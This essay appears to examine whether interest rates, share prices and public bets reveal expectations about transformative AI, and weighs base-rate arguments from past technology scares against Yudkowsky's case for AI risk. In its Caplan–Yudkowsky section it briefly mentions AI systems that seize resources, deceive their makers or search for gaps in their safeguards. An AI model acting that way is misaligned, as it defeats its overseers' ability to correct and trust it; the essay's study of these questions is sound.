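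Chow and his co-authors estimate how much money is at stake in the bond market if interest rates rise. When rates rise by one point, the price of a bond falls by a percentage roughly equal to its duration, the average wait in years for its payments. Privately held American government bonds were worth about $17 trillion and had an average duration of about four years, so a rise of three points would cut their value by 12 percent, or about $2 trillion. Chow and his co-authors attribute about half of this loss, or $1 trillion, to bonds with more than ten years to run. They doubt that professional investors would overlook such a sum.

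The first commenter on their post argued that investors had never thought about transformative AI. The commenter said that prices combine traders' judgements, and that trading firms would have no estimates of when such AI will arrive. The few traders who had estimates would control too little money to move the bond market.

Others replied that AI had been in the news all year, that the arguments were public, and that some employees of the trading firm Jane Street read LessWrong. But another commenter pointed out that Jane Street doesn't make bets on interest rates that could take years to pay off. A trader who wanted to make such a bet would have to leave and persuade someone to supply hundreds of millions of dollars. One reader thought traders might well have a view about the next five or ten years, but had none about the next thirty. If so, market prices are some evidence against very short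 timelines but not evidence about what will happen by 2050.

Both sides use historical examples. Chow and his co-authors cite the economist Armen Alchian, who noticed that shares in lithium producers rose by 461 percent after the hydrogen bomb tests of 1954 and correctly inferred that the bomb contained lithium, a fact the government had not disclosed.

The commenters argued about COVID-19 instead. American share prices began to crash on 20 February 2020, weeks after many forum readers had started preparing for a pandemic. A defender of the markets replied that 21 February was the first day on which at least three countries besides China each reported ten or more new cases. Investors may have been waiting for evidence that the virus was spreading widely, which had not been certain in January. In both cases, traders could expect to learn within months whether they were right. Someone who bets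 on AI through a 30-year bond may wait much longer, so neither example shows that markets would price transformative AI correctly.

### Reasons to save more

The argument also fails if the prospect of AI makes people want to save. Nicholas Decker gives one reason in an extract in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* Growth brings better goods as well as more of the old ones, as when televisions became both cheaper and much better. If a dollar will buy more enjoyment in the future than it does now, people should save it. In an extreme case, someone who expected a treatment in 2045 that would add decades of healthy life would have an excellent reason to save for it.

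Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could cancel the effect of growth on interest rates. The effect could also disappear, they say, if people cared only about how much they consume compared with their neighbours, since growth that enriched everyone equally would leave them no more satisfied. Neither exception applies to extinction, so in either case low rates would be weak evidence about the chance of an economic boom but would still count against a high extinction hazard.

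Uncertainty can also make people save, as a precaution against a bad outcome. If growth has a variance V, the equation gains another term:

$$r\approx\rho+\delta+\gamma g-\tfrac12\gamma^2V$$

With γ = 2, a rise in expected growth from 2 to 10 percent adds 16 points to the interest rate. The new term cancels this increase only if the standard deviation of yearly growth is about 28 points, which is enormous for a whole economy. Uncertainty on that scale is much easier to imagine for a worker who may lose her job to AI.

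Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, modelled that worker's problem. When AI takes over all human work, the wages go to whoever controls the AI, and in his model a household that is 10 percent richer on that day controls 10 percent more of it. Households therefore accumulate capital to get a larger share. Since they all start equal and save equally, they give up consumption without any of them gaining on the others.

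Interest rates rise even though so much saving reduces what capital earns in production. Capital now also brings a claim on future AI labour, and a bond does not, so nobody would hold a bond unless it paid enough to make up for this. On Cotra's timeline, the one-year rate rises from about 3 percent without the competition to almost 10 percent, and the 30-year rate from about 7 to 12 percent. With the shorter timeline from Metaculus, a website where volunteers make forecasts, the one-year rate exceeds 16 percent. But households start by saving about 80 percent of output, which Maresca himself calls extreme.

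A year later he reached the opposite result. His new model allows for differences between households, and the safe interest rate falls to near zero even though growth rises from 2 to 11 percent, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In the model, AI shifts wealth to people who own risky assets, while the households whose saving determines the price of safe bonds expect to consume less. Long-term interest rates also fall, but only slightly.

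Maresca's two models together are a serious problem for the original argument, which requires the people who set bond prices to expect to gain from the boom. Chow and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that prices reflect wealthy investors more than poor ones and that growth of 30 percent could hardly fail to benefit almost everyone. The first point is weaker if the rich hold mainly shares and leave safe bonds to cautious savers. The second assumes that people without capital would receive some of the output. In Hanson's scenario, retired humans do so only if they bought assets in time.

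### Boom and doom look alike

A sharp rise in interest rates would not show whether investors expected AI to cause rapid growth or extinction, because both expectations raise rates by similar amounts. When Chow and colleagues raised the chance of misalignment in their model from zero to 100 percent, the predicted 30-year rate rose only from 5.8 to 6.3 percent. In the earlier example of a ten-year bond, an even chance of 30 percent growth gives a rate of 9.3 percent, and an even chance of extinction gives 9.9 percent. After a decade of such growth, people would be about twenty times richer, and the bond's payment would be worth only a twentieth as much to them as it is today. That gives them almost as little reason to save as if they expected to die before receiving it.

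Comparing an ordinary bond with an inflation-linked one that matures on the same day helps only a little. Both would be worthless after extinction, so a change in the extinction risk should leave the ratio of their prices unchanged. But the ratio would also stay the same if investors expected such abundance that nobody needed money. A rise in rates could thus show that people who expect transformative AI soon are right, but not whether Yudkowsky or the optimists are right about its effects.

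### What bonds did when new models came out

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) looks at how interest rates changed around news about AI, rather than at their level. The July 2026 version uses 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. If investors take transformative AI seriously, each release should change their expectations a little, and so move the price even of government bonds, which have nothing to do with AI.

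Long-term yields fell. The average decline exceeded a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and it lasted for about six weeks after a release. It began before the release date, perhaps because outsiders sometimes had early access to the models. (A summary by MIT Sloan of an earlier version, which covered 15 releases, says that bond prices fell. In fact a bond's price rises when its yield falls.)

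Many other things move bond yields, so Andrews and Farboodi checked how often chance alone would produce such a pattern. They drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year as the real releases, and measured yields around those dates. Within 15 trading days of a release, the declines were larger than chance would easily explain, with a p-value of about 0.04 after correcting for testing many bonds at once. Within 30 days, the p-value was 0.13, above the usual threshold of 0.05. A second test, which kept the release dates and shifted the yields in time, gave p-values of 0.08 and 0.15 for the same two windows. Together, the tests provide moderate evidence that the declines were not due to chance.

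They also sorted the releases by how Metaculus forecasts changed. The median forecast date for the arrival of general AI moved closer around the time of 17 releases and further away around the time of the other 13. Yields fell mainly around the releases in the first group, which seemed to bring good news about progress. The Ramsey rule predicts the opposite if faster progress means faster growth or more danger.

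In their simplest model, with γ = 2, the average decline corresponds to a fall of 0.049 points in expected yearly growth, or of 0.098 points in the yearly probability of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or the end of scarcity. The second figure is twice the first because the equation multiplies growth by γ. Thirty such changes add up to a fall of about 1.5 points in expected growth, or of 2.9 points in the yearly risk. But the American 30-year real rate was only 1.6 percent at the end of 2022, which under the simple equation is too low to have included a yearly risk of 2.9 percent that later disappeared. Falling fear of extinction therefore cannot be the whole explanation, unless the fear kept rising again between releases.

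Andrews and Farboodi consider several other explanations for the fall in yields, including Maresca's second model. AI might also enrich people who save much of their income and want somewhere safe to keep it, or faster growth might improve the American government's finances and make its debt safer. None of these directly explains why yields did not rise after releases that brought bad news, though Andrews and Farboodi found signs that even those releases raised some other forecasts of what AI would be able to do. They also cite a study by Björkegren, which found that yields rose when companies released models that anyone can download.

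Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors do take the possibility of transformative AI seriously. Their results fit that view but undermine the way Chow and his co-authors wanted to use interest rates. If good news about AI can lower yields, low yields are no longer a clear sign that investors don't expect transformative AI.

### Share prices and the position in 2026

Bond and share prices had not settled the matter by late 2026. In an interview recorded on 31 March for the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin was still explaining why interest rates did not yet reflect the growth that Silicon Valley expected. Both interpretations from 2023 were still possible, and research had added a third, that rates might not rise at all.

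High prices for AI shares seem to point the other way, but they are even harder to interpret. Consider a portfolio of shares whose dividends D grow as fast as the economy. Its price is

$$\frac{P}{D}=\frac{1}{r-g}=\frac{1}{\rho+\delta+(\gamma-1)g}$$

Faster growth increases future dividends, but it also raises the interest rate that investors use to discount them. The two effects cancel if γ is 1, and shares lose value if γ is above 1. With γ = 2 and impatience of 1 percent, a rise in growth from 2 to 30 percent would cut the price from 33 times the dividend to about three times. A 5 percent extinction hazard with ordinary growth would cut the price to 12.5 times the dividend.

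The shares of a single AI company could still rise sharply, since its profits might grow much faster than the economy. Chow and colleagues point out that this requires the company to keep the profits. A government might nationalise it, and OpenAI had promised by 2023 to limit what its investors could earn. The public may also be unable to buy shares in the company that builds transformative AI. OpenAI, for example, was not listed on any stock exchange in 2023.

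People may buy AI shares because they fear the technology. Chen (2026), an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, had no idea whether AI would replace his entire job within six years. He reasoned that technology shares would probably rise if it did, so owning some would partly insure him. If many workers thought this way, AI shares would be expensive even if most buyers hoped the boom would never come. The danger of a catastrophe that leaves no shareholders could also affect share prices only by lowering them, and nobody knows how high they would be without it.

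### Why the worried do not short the market

Cowen has asked why people who are convinced that AI will end the world don't bet on it in financial markets. The blog Strange Loop Canon describes two common answers to Cowen's question. One is that they did act on their beliefs, by buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, and got rich. But that was a bet that AI would become important, and it would have paid just as well if AI were harmless. The other answer is that nobody can bet on an event so sudden and hard to foresee.

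Chow and colleagues explain how to short long-term government bonds, which means betting that their price will fall. If real rates rose by three percentage points, a fund holding such bonds with a duration of 20 years would lose about 60 percent of its value, and a person who had shorted the fund would gain as much. At least one prominent figure, Paul Christiano, who works on AI safety, had written publicly that he had shorted 30-year government bonds.

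The bet pays only if other investors become frightened, or expect a boom, while there is still time to spend the winnings. Yudkowsky's foom would leave no such time. Strange Loop Canon replies that a person who relies on this excuse has to believe both that the danger is real and that nobody else will see it until it is too late. Anyone who thinks the public will come to see the danger should expect to profit when it does, for example from options that pay out if share prices collapse.

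How good an excuse this is depends on the yearly chance of a panic. Suppose an option costs $1 a year and pays $20 in a panic. It is worth buying only if the chance of a panic is above 5 percent a year. A 50 percent risk of doom over ten years implies a constant yearly risk of 6.7 percent. If someone who holds that view thinks one catastrophe in five would come with a visible warning, the yearly chance of a panic that leads to doom is only 1.3 percent. Despite her high estimate of doom, the option is not worth buying unless she also expects false alarms.

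Timing is also a problem, because a person who shorts bonds has to keep paying while rates stay low and may run out of money before they rise. *Strange Loop Canon* jokes that a bank would gladly write an "AI Collapse Linked Note" for anyone with a few million dollars. It at first doubts the excuses of Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz, but ends by agreeing that someone who can predict neither the path nor the date has very little to bet on.

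Chow and colleagues suggest borrowing, which works even in a foom. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that humanity will be extinct next year. A person who borrows $10 at no interest would then repay only $5 on average, and the loan would be fair only at an interest rate of 100 percent. She could spend the money on herself or give it to AI safety researchers.

Caplan likewise says he has never met a "doomer" who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years, and he thinks they would if they took their view seriously. A reader of *Strange Loop Canon* had met people who proudly said they were not saving for retirement because of AI, though he suspected some were making excuses.

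People who believe the world may end soon gain surprisingly little by spending their money sooner. Suppose someone has $2 million to spend over 40 years, earns no interest, and believes there is a 50 percent chance that the world will end in ten years. With log utility, she should spend $80,000 a year for the first ten years and $40,000 a year after that, instead of $50,000 throughout. The change is worth only as much to her as spending 5.6 percent more in every year she is alive, and it leaves her poorer in old age if the world survives. Many people would not bother, and few banks would lend a large sum to someone who planned to spend it all before repayment was due. The fact that worried people don't spend lavishly is therefore only weak evidence that they don't believe what they say.

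### Caplan's end-of-the-world bets

Caplan's doubts about AI catastrophe rest mainly on the record of failed predictions, and he likes to bet on his opinions. In January 2017 he announced a bet with Yudkowsky. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 up front, because Yudkowsky could not collect if the world ended. Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if misaligned AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. By their definition, the world has not ended if biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface. Caplan also wins if someone deliberately destroys the world with an AI that does exactly as it is told.

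For Caplan, the bet is an investment that doubles in 13 years, a real return of 5.5 percent a year. He described it as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below that level. He thought rates that high were very unlikely, but still vastly more likely than Yudkowsky's catastrophe.

Yudkowsky comes out ahead on average only if what he expects to repay is worth less than what he received. If p is the probability of doom by 2030 and i is the real interest rate he could earn on the money, the condition is

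$$200\,(1-p)<100\,(1+i)^{13}$$

With no interest, the bet favors Yudkowsky only if the probability of catastrophe by 2030 is above 50 percent. At 2 percent interest, $100 grows to $129 by 2030, and the probability has to be above 35 percent. This could suggest that Yudkowsky put the risk at more than a third.

In a comment on the announcement, Yudkowsky stressed that the bet did not necessarily represent a strong view about when the world would end. He explained that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each in 2016, one against the Go program AlphaGo and one against Donald Trump, while Caplan kept winning his. He had therefore asked, half in jest, to bet that the world would end, so that Caplan's luck would save it. The terms required Caplan to announce that Yudkowsky strongly preferred the world to survive.

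The economist Scott Sumner asked how the arrangement differed from any other loan, since a mortgage would also go unpaid if the world ended. His question points to the bet's main weakness as a measure of belief. If Yudkowsky could borrow from a bank at a real rate of 4 percent, he would owe about $167 in 2030 on a $100 loan, and again only if the world survived. A pessimist with good credit should therefore borrow from the bank and refuse Caplan's offer, whether he thinks the risk is 5 percent or 95 percent.

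Credit risk makes Caplan's side of the bet harder to interpret. If he thought there was a 10 percent chance that Yudkowsky would fail to pay, his expected return would drop from 5.5 to 4.6 percent a year, just as it would if he put the chance of doom at 10 percent. One commenter thought the most important question was whether either man, or his heirs, would remember the bet in 2030. Another remarked that the sums were trivial compared with their incomes, so losing would cost neither man much. Both had more to gain or lose in reputation than in money.

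For years, Caplan found no one else to take his bet. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan 2026) reports that Greg Colburn accepted $250 and will repay $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world still exists on 1 January 2030. That is the same date as in Yudkowsky's bet but less than four years away, so Caplan's return is about 19 percent a year or more above inflation. If Colburn could otherwise earn 2 percent a year, the probability of doom would have to be about 46 percent for him to break even on average. His bet is better evidence of alarm than Yudkowsky's, since few people with good credit have to pay that much to borrow. But the bet is for only $250, and Colburn may have enjoyed making it.

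Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, accepted a bet with Caplan that involves no loan. Under the terms Caplan gives in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if world output in any year up to the end of 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Karnofsky thinks AI will change the economy dramatically, but he hasn't decided whether the change will be good or bad. Quadrupling output in 20 years takes growth of about 7 percent a year, which is well above any on record but far short of 30 percent.

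The winnings, like a bond's payout, would be worth less to Karnofsky in a future where he is richer. If they were worth the same in every future, he should accept the bet if he puts the chance of either outcome above one in six. Suppose instead that he has log utility and his consumption follows world output, which grows by 3 percent a year in normal times. If he expected only a boom, he would need a probability of about 31 percent, because $5,000 would mean little to him once he was four times richer. If he expected only a collapse, 5 percent would be enough. Since he expects some mixture of the two, an outsider can't tell how likely he thinks either of them is.

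Caplan judges his own bet, so Karnofsky's acceptance is a sign of trust as well as belief. If either man dies before the outcome is clear, nobody pays, although a substitute judge will still name a winner. The money therefore depends on whether AI causes an upheaval that both men survive. A commenter on the 2017 bet described another bet that is closer to the point in dispute. The commenter paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008 and will receive $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if somebody creates a misaligned superintelligence and the world is not destroyed.

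## Whether past technology scares lower the odds

When Caplan (2017) announced his bet with Yudkowsky, he called the fear of hostile AI "fanciful". His main reason is that people have predicted disaster from new technology and economic growth for centuries, and the disasters have mostly not come. He therefore thinks a new prediction of the same kind should start with a low probability.

algon33, in *The Doomers Were Right*, lists some standard examples: Socrates thought books would harm people's memory, and later critics expected coffee shops to destroy the social order. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) adds that so many expected apocalypses, spreading through society in such similar ways, suggest a common cause that has nothing to do with how plausible any one of them is.

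If that is right, a warning is poor evidence of danger. Suppose, with invented figures, that people warn of disaster from 90 percent of dangerous technologies and 60 percent of harmless ones. A warning then multiplies the odds of danger by 1.5, raising a 2 percent risk to 3 percent. If people warned about only 6 percent of harmless technologies, a warning would raise the same risk to 23 percent. But false alarms can't push the risk below what it would have been without the warning. Showing that the risk is lower than that requires evidence about how often disasters happen.

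### Caplan's challenge

Caplan offered such evidence in an Econlib post of 24 March 2016. He named five forces that had "worked wonders within the observed range": industrialisation, population growth, computers, nuclear physics and immigration. Each has a nightmare scenario, such as mass famine for population growth and hostile AI for computers. He wrote that most people take a few of these nightmares seriously on ideological grounds and dismiss the rest.

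He proposed estimating the odds in three steps. First, he would consider the base rate of true disasters, which must be extremely low because humanity can't have been "lucky a million times in a row". Second, he would look at the length of the good record, giving heavy weight to centuries of success. Third, he would ask how long people have been predicting doom from the same source. A fear that began in 1750 deserves less weight than one that began ten years ago, because it shows how prone people are to panic about the subject. He challenged people who were "selectively morbid" to explain why their own nightmares were more compelling than the others.

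One reader cited Adam Smith, who wrote that although England had grown much richer over the previous century, hardly five years had passed without some book or pamphlet claiming to show that the country was in decline. Smith thought many of the writers were honest and intelligent.

In January 2017, Caplan wrote on Econlib that he had raised his odds of a major disaster, such as nuclear war, from 1 percent to 2 percent for the five years to 2021. At 2 percent every five years, the risk over a century would be about 33 percent.

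The phrase "within the observed range" raises a more serious difficulty. Another reader objected that the open borders Caplan favours would be a break with past immigration, so the good record of past immigration is little evidence about them. The same objection applies to AI. Computers have an excellent record, but it dates from a time when people were far better than computers at planning, persuasion and most other things that bring power.

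### The Simon–Ehrlich wager

Economists who distrust predictions of doom often cite a bet between the economist Julian Simon and the biologist Paul Ehrlich. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), Ehrlich warned that population growth would outrun food and other resources. Simon expected people to respond to scarcity by finding new supplies and substitutes, and in 1980 he let Ehrlich choose any raw materials for the bet. Ehrlich and his colleagues chose $200 worth each of copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. If the basket cost more than $1,000 after ten years, adjusted for inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if it cost less, Ehrlich would. The world's population grew by more than 800 million in that decade, but all five metals became cheaper in real terms, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

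Simon was lucky in the dates of his bet with Ehrlich. In *Luck or skill?*, Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010) recalculated the bet for every ten-year period from 1900 to 2008 and found that Ehrlich would have won 61.6 percent of the 99 bets. Neighbouring periods share nine of their ten years, though, so the 99 results contain little more information than ten separate decades. An earlier study they cite used separate decades and found that Simon would have won five out of ten by large margins, as well as a single bet over the whole century. According to Kirchner's *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years*, Simon would have been ahead for the first 99 years of a bet made in 1900, but the winner depends on the dates and the choice of materials.

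Econlib's *A Longer-Term Simon-Ehrlich Bet* quotes a comparison by Hannah Ritchie, who found that the prices of the five metals in the bet were not much different in 2022 from those in 1900, although the world's population had grown almost fivefold. This counts against Ehrlich's theory, even if he would have won many of the bets over shorter periods.

In 1995 Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider offered Simon fifteen more bets, on trends such as carbon dioxide in the air and firewood per person. Simon refused because he wanted to bet on human welfare itself. Caplan's Bet On It post *Truth Serum* describes a later study, which found that Ehrlich and Schneider would have won eleven of the bets and Simon one, with three unclear. On the measures Simon preferred, including life expectancy and food supply, he would have lost only on skin cancer.

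The wager is good evidence about dangers that show up early in prices. When a metal becomes scarce, its price rises long before it runs out, and anyone who finds a substitute can make money. A misaligned AI that hid its aims would give no such warning. People could still profit from making AI more reliable, but only in ways that customers notice.

### From failed predictions to a probability

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for turning a record like this into a number. If s out of n earlier predictions came true, the probability that the next one will is

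$$P=\frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that fifty earlier predictions of technological catastrophe all failed. Laplace's rule of succession then gives the next one a 1 in 52 chance of coming true, or about 2 percent.

The rule starts from ignorance about p, the share of such predictions that come true, and treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Each failure has a probability of 1 − p, so fifty failures make high values of p very unlikely. The average of what remains is

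$$\frac{\int_0^1 p\,(1-p)^{50}\,dp}{\int_0^1 (1-p)^{50}\,dp}=\frac{1}{52}$$

A two percent chance of extinction is not negligible. In Jones's model, it is about the most that a society with γ = 3 would accept in return for faster growth.

The result also depends heavily on how many past scares are counted. Caplan's "million times" would give odds of about one in a million. A reader calling himself Koenfucius replied that people had no means of wrecking the world until perhaps ten generations ago, so the first 999,995 escapes required no luck. That leaves five, for which Laplace's rule gives 1 in 7, or 14 percent.

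### Which cases to count

Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, has compared fears about AI to old fears about coffee. Alexander replied on Astral Codex Ten that people also worried too little about tobacco and leaded petrol, which did enormous harm. Anyone who cites past panics must first show that panics are more common than neglected dangers, and Alexander thinks nobody has. He admits that his own side makes the same mistake. The computer scientist Stuart Russell often points out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic energy less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, but one wrong denial doesn't show that other denials are wrong.

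Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, examined 88 cases that critics had described as needless alarms about health or the environment. They judged only four to be false alarms: the American response to swine flu in 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and a maize disease. About a third of the 88 were real risks, such as acid rain, and in another third the science was still unsettled. Most of the cases came from a few works about exaggerated scares, so one would have expected many more of them to be false alarms.

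Four is too low a count of false alarms for judging past technology scares. Hansen and Tickner included a case only if a government had regulated the supposed danger, which excludes the claim that the measles vaccine causes autism. In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) criticised an earlier publication of the same analysis for calling risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated harm, for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values.

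Dismissing a warning that turns out to be right can do great harm. A British factory inspector, Lucy Deane, warned about asbestos in 1898. In 1906 a doctor assured a government inquiry that employers were now taking considerable trouble to keep workers from inhaling the dust. Slides from CCCEP (2015), a British research centre on climate economics, give an estimate that the Netherlands would have avoided 34,000 deaths if it had banned asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993.

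Asbestos and leaded petrol harmed many people, but neither killed everyone. The probability people infer from past technology scares therefore depends on which outcome they count, as well as on which cases they include.

| Cases | Outcome counted | Number | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 technology scares (illustration) | Extinction | 0 of 50 | 2% |
| Hansen and Tickner's alleged false alarms | Extinction | 0 of 88 | 1% |
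| The same 88 cases | A real risk | about 29 | 33% |
| Escapes since people could wreck the world (Koenfucius) | Disaster | 0 of 5 | 14% |
| Species that met a more intelligent successor (Alexander's rough count) | Displacement | 12 of 12 | 93% |

People who choose the first row focus on AI being new and frightening, while those who choose the last row focus on the possibility that it may be more capable than humans. Neither group can defend its choice without saying what would cause the disaster. The comparison with species also has an obvious weakness, since Neanderthals did not design and train modern humans to be useful to them.

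Some of the predictions may have failed because people acted on them. A software engineer commenting on Caplan's blog had once hoped that hostile AI would turn out like the Y2K bug, a serious fault that did little damage because programmers spent years fixing it. Nielsen (2024) says in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* that a strong enough argument that something is dangerous changes what people do about it. If five of the fifty predicted disasters would have happened without the warnings, Laplace's rule puts the risk when nobody acts at 6 in 52, or 12 percent.

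### Observer selection

A correct prediction of human extinction would leave nobody to record it. Any list of such predictions that living people draw up will contain only failures, whether the risk was tiny or large. Let h be the chance of extinction over some past period. Then

$$P(\text{record shows no extinction}\mid h,\ \text{someone is alive to read it})=1$$

for every value of h below 1. On this reasoning, humanity's survival can't distinguish a risk of 1 percent from one of 50 percent.

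Koenfucius compares humanity to a trader who has beaten the market for twenty quarters in a row and credits his own skill. If a million traders guessed at random, with an even chance of success each quarter, about one would have such a record. Many planets may likewise have met a terrible fate without anyone on Earth knowing.

Philosophers disagree about how much our survival tells us about past risk, given that we could not have observed our own extinction. In an example from John Leslie, a man faces a firing squad and every shot misses. He could never have observed his own death, but he could still reasonably suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose. By the same logic, humanity's long survival is some evidence that past risk was low, but there were no superhuman machines in that past.

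The problem is much smaller for disasters that leave survivors. A nuclear war would probably leave many, so the absence of one between two nuclear-armed countries since 1945 is evidence about the risk. If the yearly risk had been 5 percent, the chance of getting through 81 years without a nuclear war would have been under 2 percent. At a yearly risk of 1 percent, it would have been 44 percent, so the record can't rule out a risk of that size, which would add up to a 63 percent chance of nuclear war over a century. Counting only wars also leaves out near-misses. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet officer Vasili Arkhipov refused to agree to fire a nuclear torpedo, and Yudkowsky asks what would have happened if Arkhipov had had a hotter temper.

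Smaller AI accidents would also leave survivors to report them. But a record without serious accidents is reassuring only if the danger grows gradually, and Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz expect it to arrive suddenly.

### Yudkowsky's reply and Caplan's answer

Yudkowsky answered Caplan within days, and Caplan published the reply on 29 March. He asked which of four statements Caplan denied. The first two were orthogonality and instrumental convergence. The third was that AI might gain ability very fast or end up far more capable than people, and the fourth was that the first three together make hostile AI a critical problem.

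He agreed that technology had been good for humanity so far, but called this a "surface" generalisation about outcomes, whereas the law of gravity is a deeper one. If astronomers saw a giant asteroid approaching, nobody would expect it to change course because living standards had always risen. The good record also came entirely from human brains, and Yudkowsky compares relying on it to drawing billiard balls from one barrel to predict the colour of those in another. Laplace's rule depends on the assumption that the next case comes from the same barrel.

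He could answer the charge of selective pessimism because he had a causal model in which AI leads to ruin by default, but no such model for Caplan's other disaster scenarios. He would have to learn something very surprising about immigration to believe it could destroy the future.

That answer is incomplete, because Ehrlich had a causal model too. He was right that population was growing fast and that the Earth is finite, but his model left out how people would respond. Yudkowsky does give reasons to expect a poor response: developers' immediate incentives don't require them to solve the long-term problems, and a flawed system may actively search for gaps in its safeguards. These are checkable claims about companies and machines, so they need separate evidence.

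In reply, Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" and accepted instrumental convergence. He rejected the third statement, at least in spirit, because he thought Hanson had won the argument about foom, and the fourth because no person or group is automatically nice either. He thought Yudkowsky needed to show that AIs had "a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice". Caplan found even this plausible, but only because governments would build such AIs deliberately, and that scared him no more than existing bad governments did.

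Caplan was right to ask for the stronger premise, and *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* later criticised common uses of the orthogonality thesis on the same grounds. But one reader noticed a tension in his answer. If most goals give an AI reason to seize resources and deceive its makers, as Caplan had agreed, developers could build a dangerous system by accident. Caplan can avoid this conclusion only by arguing that real systems won't pursue goals so single-mindedly, or won't become capable enough for that to be dangerous. Yudkowsky asked which he believed, but Caplan did not answer in that discussion.

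By this stage both men were arguing about the mechanism. Caplan's main objection was about the speed of progress and did not rely on the record of failed scares. He said he would be grateful to have self-driving cars within ten years. By 2020, driverless taxis were carrying paying passengers in Phoenix. Yudkowsky refused to name a date for advanced AI, but said he would be surprised if a machine could match people in any ability testable in an hour's conversation and life still went on as usual two years later.

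### How far evidence can move a base rate

A base rate gives the odds to start from, and evidence about the mechanism then multiplies them:

$$\text{new odds}=\text{starting odds}\times\frac{P(\text{evidence}\mid\text{danger})}{P(\text{evidence}\mid\text{no danger})}$$

To reach Carlsmith's 10 percent, someone who starts at 1 in 52 needs evidence that is about 6 times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. The evidence must be 25 times as likely to reach Alexander's 33 percent, and about 200 times as likely to reach Hendrycks's 80 percent. Someone who starts at 1 in 7 is already above 10 percent and needs evidence 24 times as likely to reach 80 percent.

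Observations of an asteroid's orbit can change the odds of an impact by a factor of millions, so the base rate soon stops mattering. Arguments about machines that nobody has built are much weaker evidence. Yudkowsky accepted that the laws governing such machines would not look as "crisp" to other people as they did to him.

Nielsen suspects that training explains part of the disagreement. Physicists and chemists know how much power can be hidden in ordinary matter, and he thinks economists have little feeling for it. William Leahy, an American admiral who knew explosives well but had experience only with chemical ones, said that the atomic bomb would never go off.

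Szilard and Einstein, however, told President Roosevelt which materials could sustain a chain reaction and why, rather than asking him to trust their intuition. Nielsen doubts that anyone can give a similar account of a superintelligent AI, because if a person can describe a route to extinction in detail, finding it does not take superhuman intelligence. If he is right, the evidence about the mechanism will stay relatively weak, and people's conclusions will continue to depend heavily on which past cases they start from.

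## Whether automated research would make growth explode

Caplan's main objection to Yudkowsky was about how fast an AI could become more capable. Yudkowsky and Hanson had argued about this in words in 2008, but growth economists can write the question as an equation because they already have one for how research produces new technology.

### When better technology speeds up research

Let A be the level of technology and R the amount of research effort. The idea production function gives the technology that research adds each year:

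$$\dot A=kA^{\phi}R^{\lambda}$$

Here k is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. It is 1 if twice as many researchers make twice as many discoveries, and lower if they often duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ measures how past discoveries affect new ones. It is positive if past discoveries make the next one easier, and negative if the next one is harder because researchers have already found the easy ideas.

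With a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate falls over time whenever φ is below 1. But if AI does the research, effort can grow along with technology. If the two grow in proportion, the growth rate becomes

$$\frac{\dot A}{A}=kA^{\phi+\lambda-1}$$

Growth then accelerates if φ + λ is above 1 and slows if the sum is below 1. The table shows how long technology takes to improve if λ is 1 and growth starts at 10 percent a year.

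| Who does the research | φ | Twofold | Eightfold | Thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | −1 | 10 years | 70 years | 9,990 years |
| AI | 0 | 7 years | 21 years | 69 years |
| AI | 0.2 | 6 years | 17 years | 37 years |
| A fixed number of people | 0.2 | 9 years | 53 years | about 3,100 years |

In the first row, technology improves by the same amount every year, so its growth rate halves each time the level of technology doubles. In the third row, the growth rate keeps rising, and the equation gives infinite technology after 50 years. The equation can therefore hold only for a while, like the faster curve in *AI 2027*.

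The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines. The first row is a counterexample, because AI does all the research and progress still slows. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make the same objection to Good in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They cite studies of industries from farming to semiconductors that estimate φ to be well below 1, which is why steady progress in those industries has required more and more research.

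### Why a century of automation left growth steady

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, circulated in 2015, William Nordhaus searched economic statistics for early signs of explosive growth. If machines were close to replacing human work in general, productivity growth should be speeding up and owners of capital should be receiving a rising share of income. Most of his tests were negative, and he concluded that a singularity was not near. His tests would miss an acceleration that began inside a few AI companies and had not reached the rest of the economy.

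Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones explained how automation can continue for a century without speeding up growth. The economist Matt Clancy simplified their model in *The Great Inflection?*, his debate with Besiroglu in the magazine *Asterisk* in June 2023. In his version, inventing things takes an enormous number of tasks, all of them necessary. Innovation gets harder, so every task takes 1 percent more work each year. Machines also take over 1 percent of the tasks each year, and the people who did them move to the tasks that remain. The two effects cancel, and the economy keeps growing at 2 percent.

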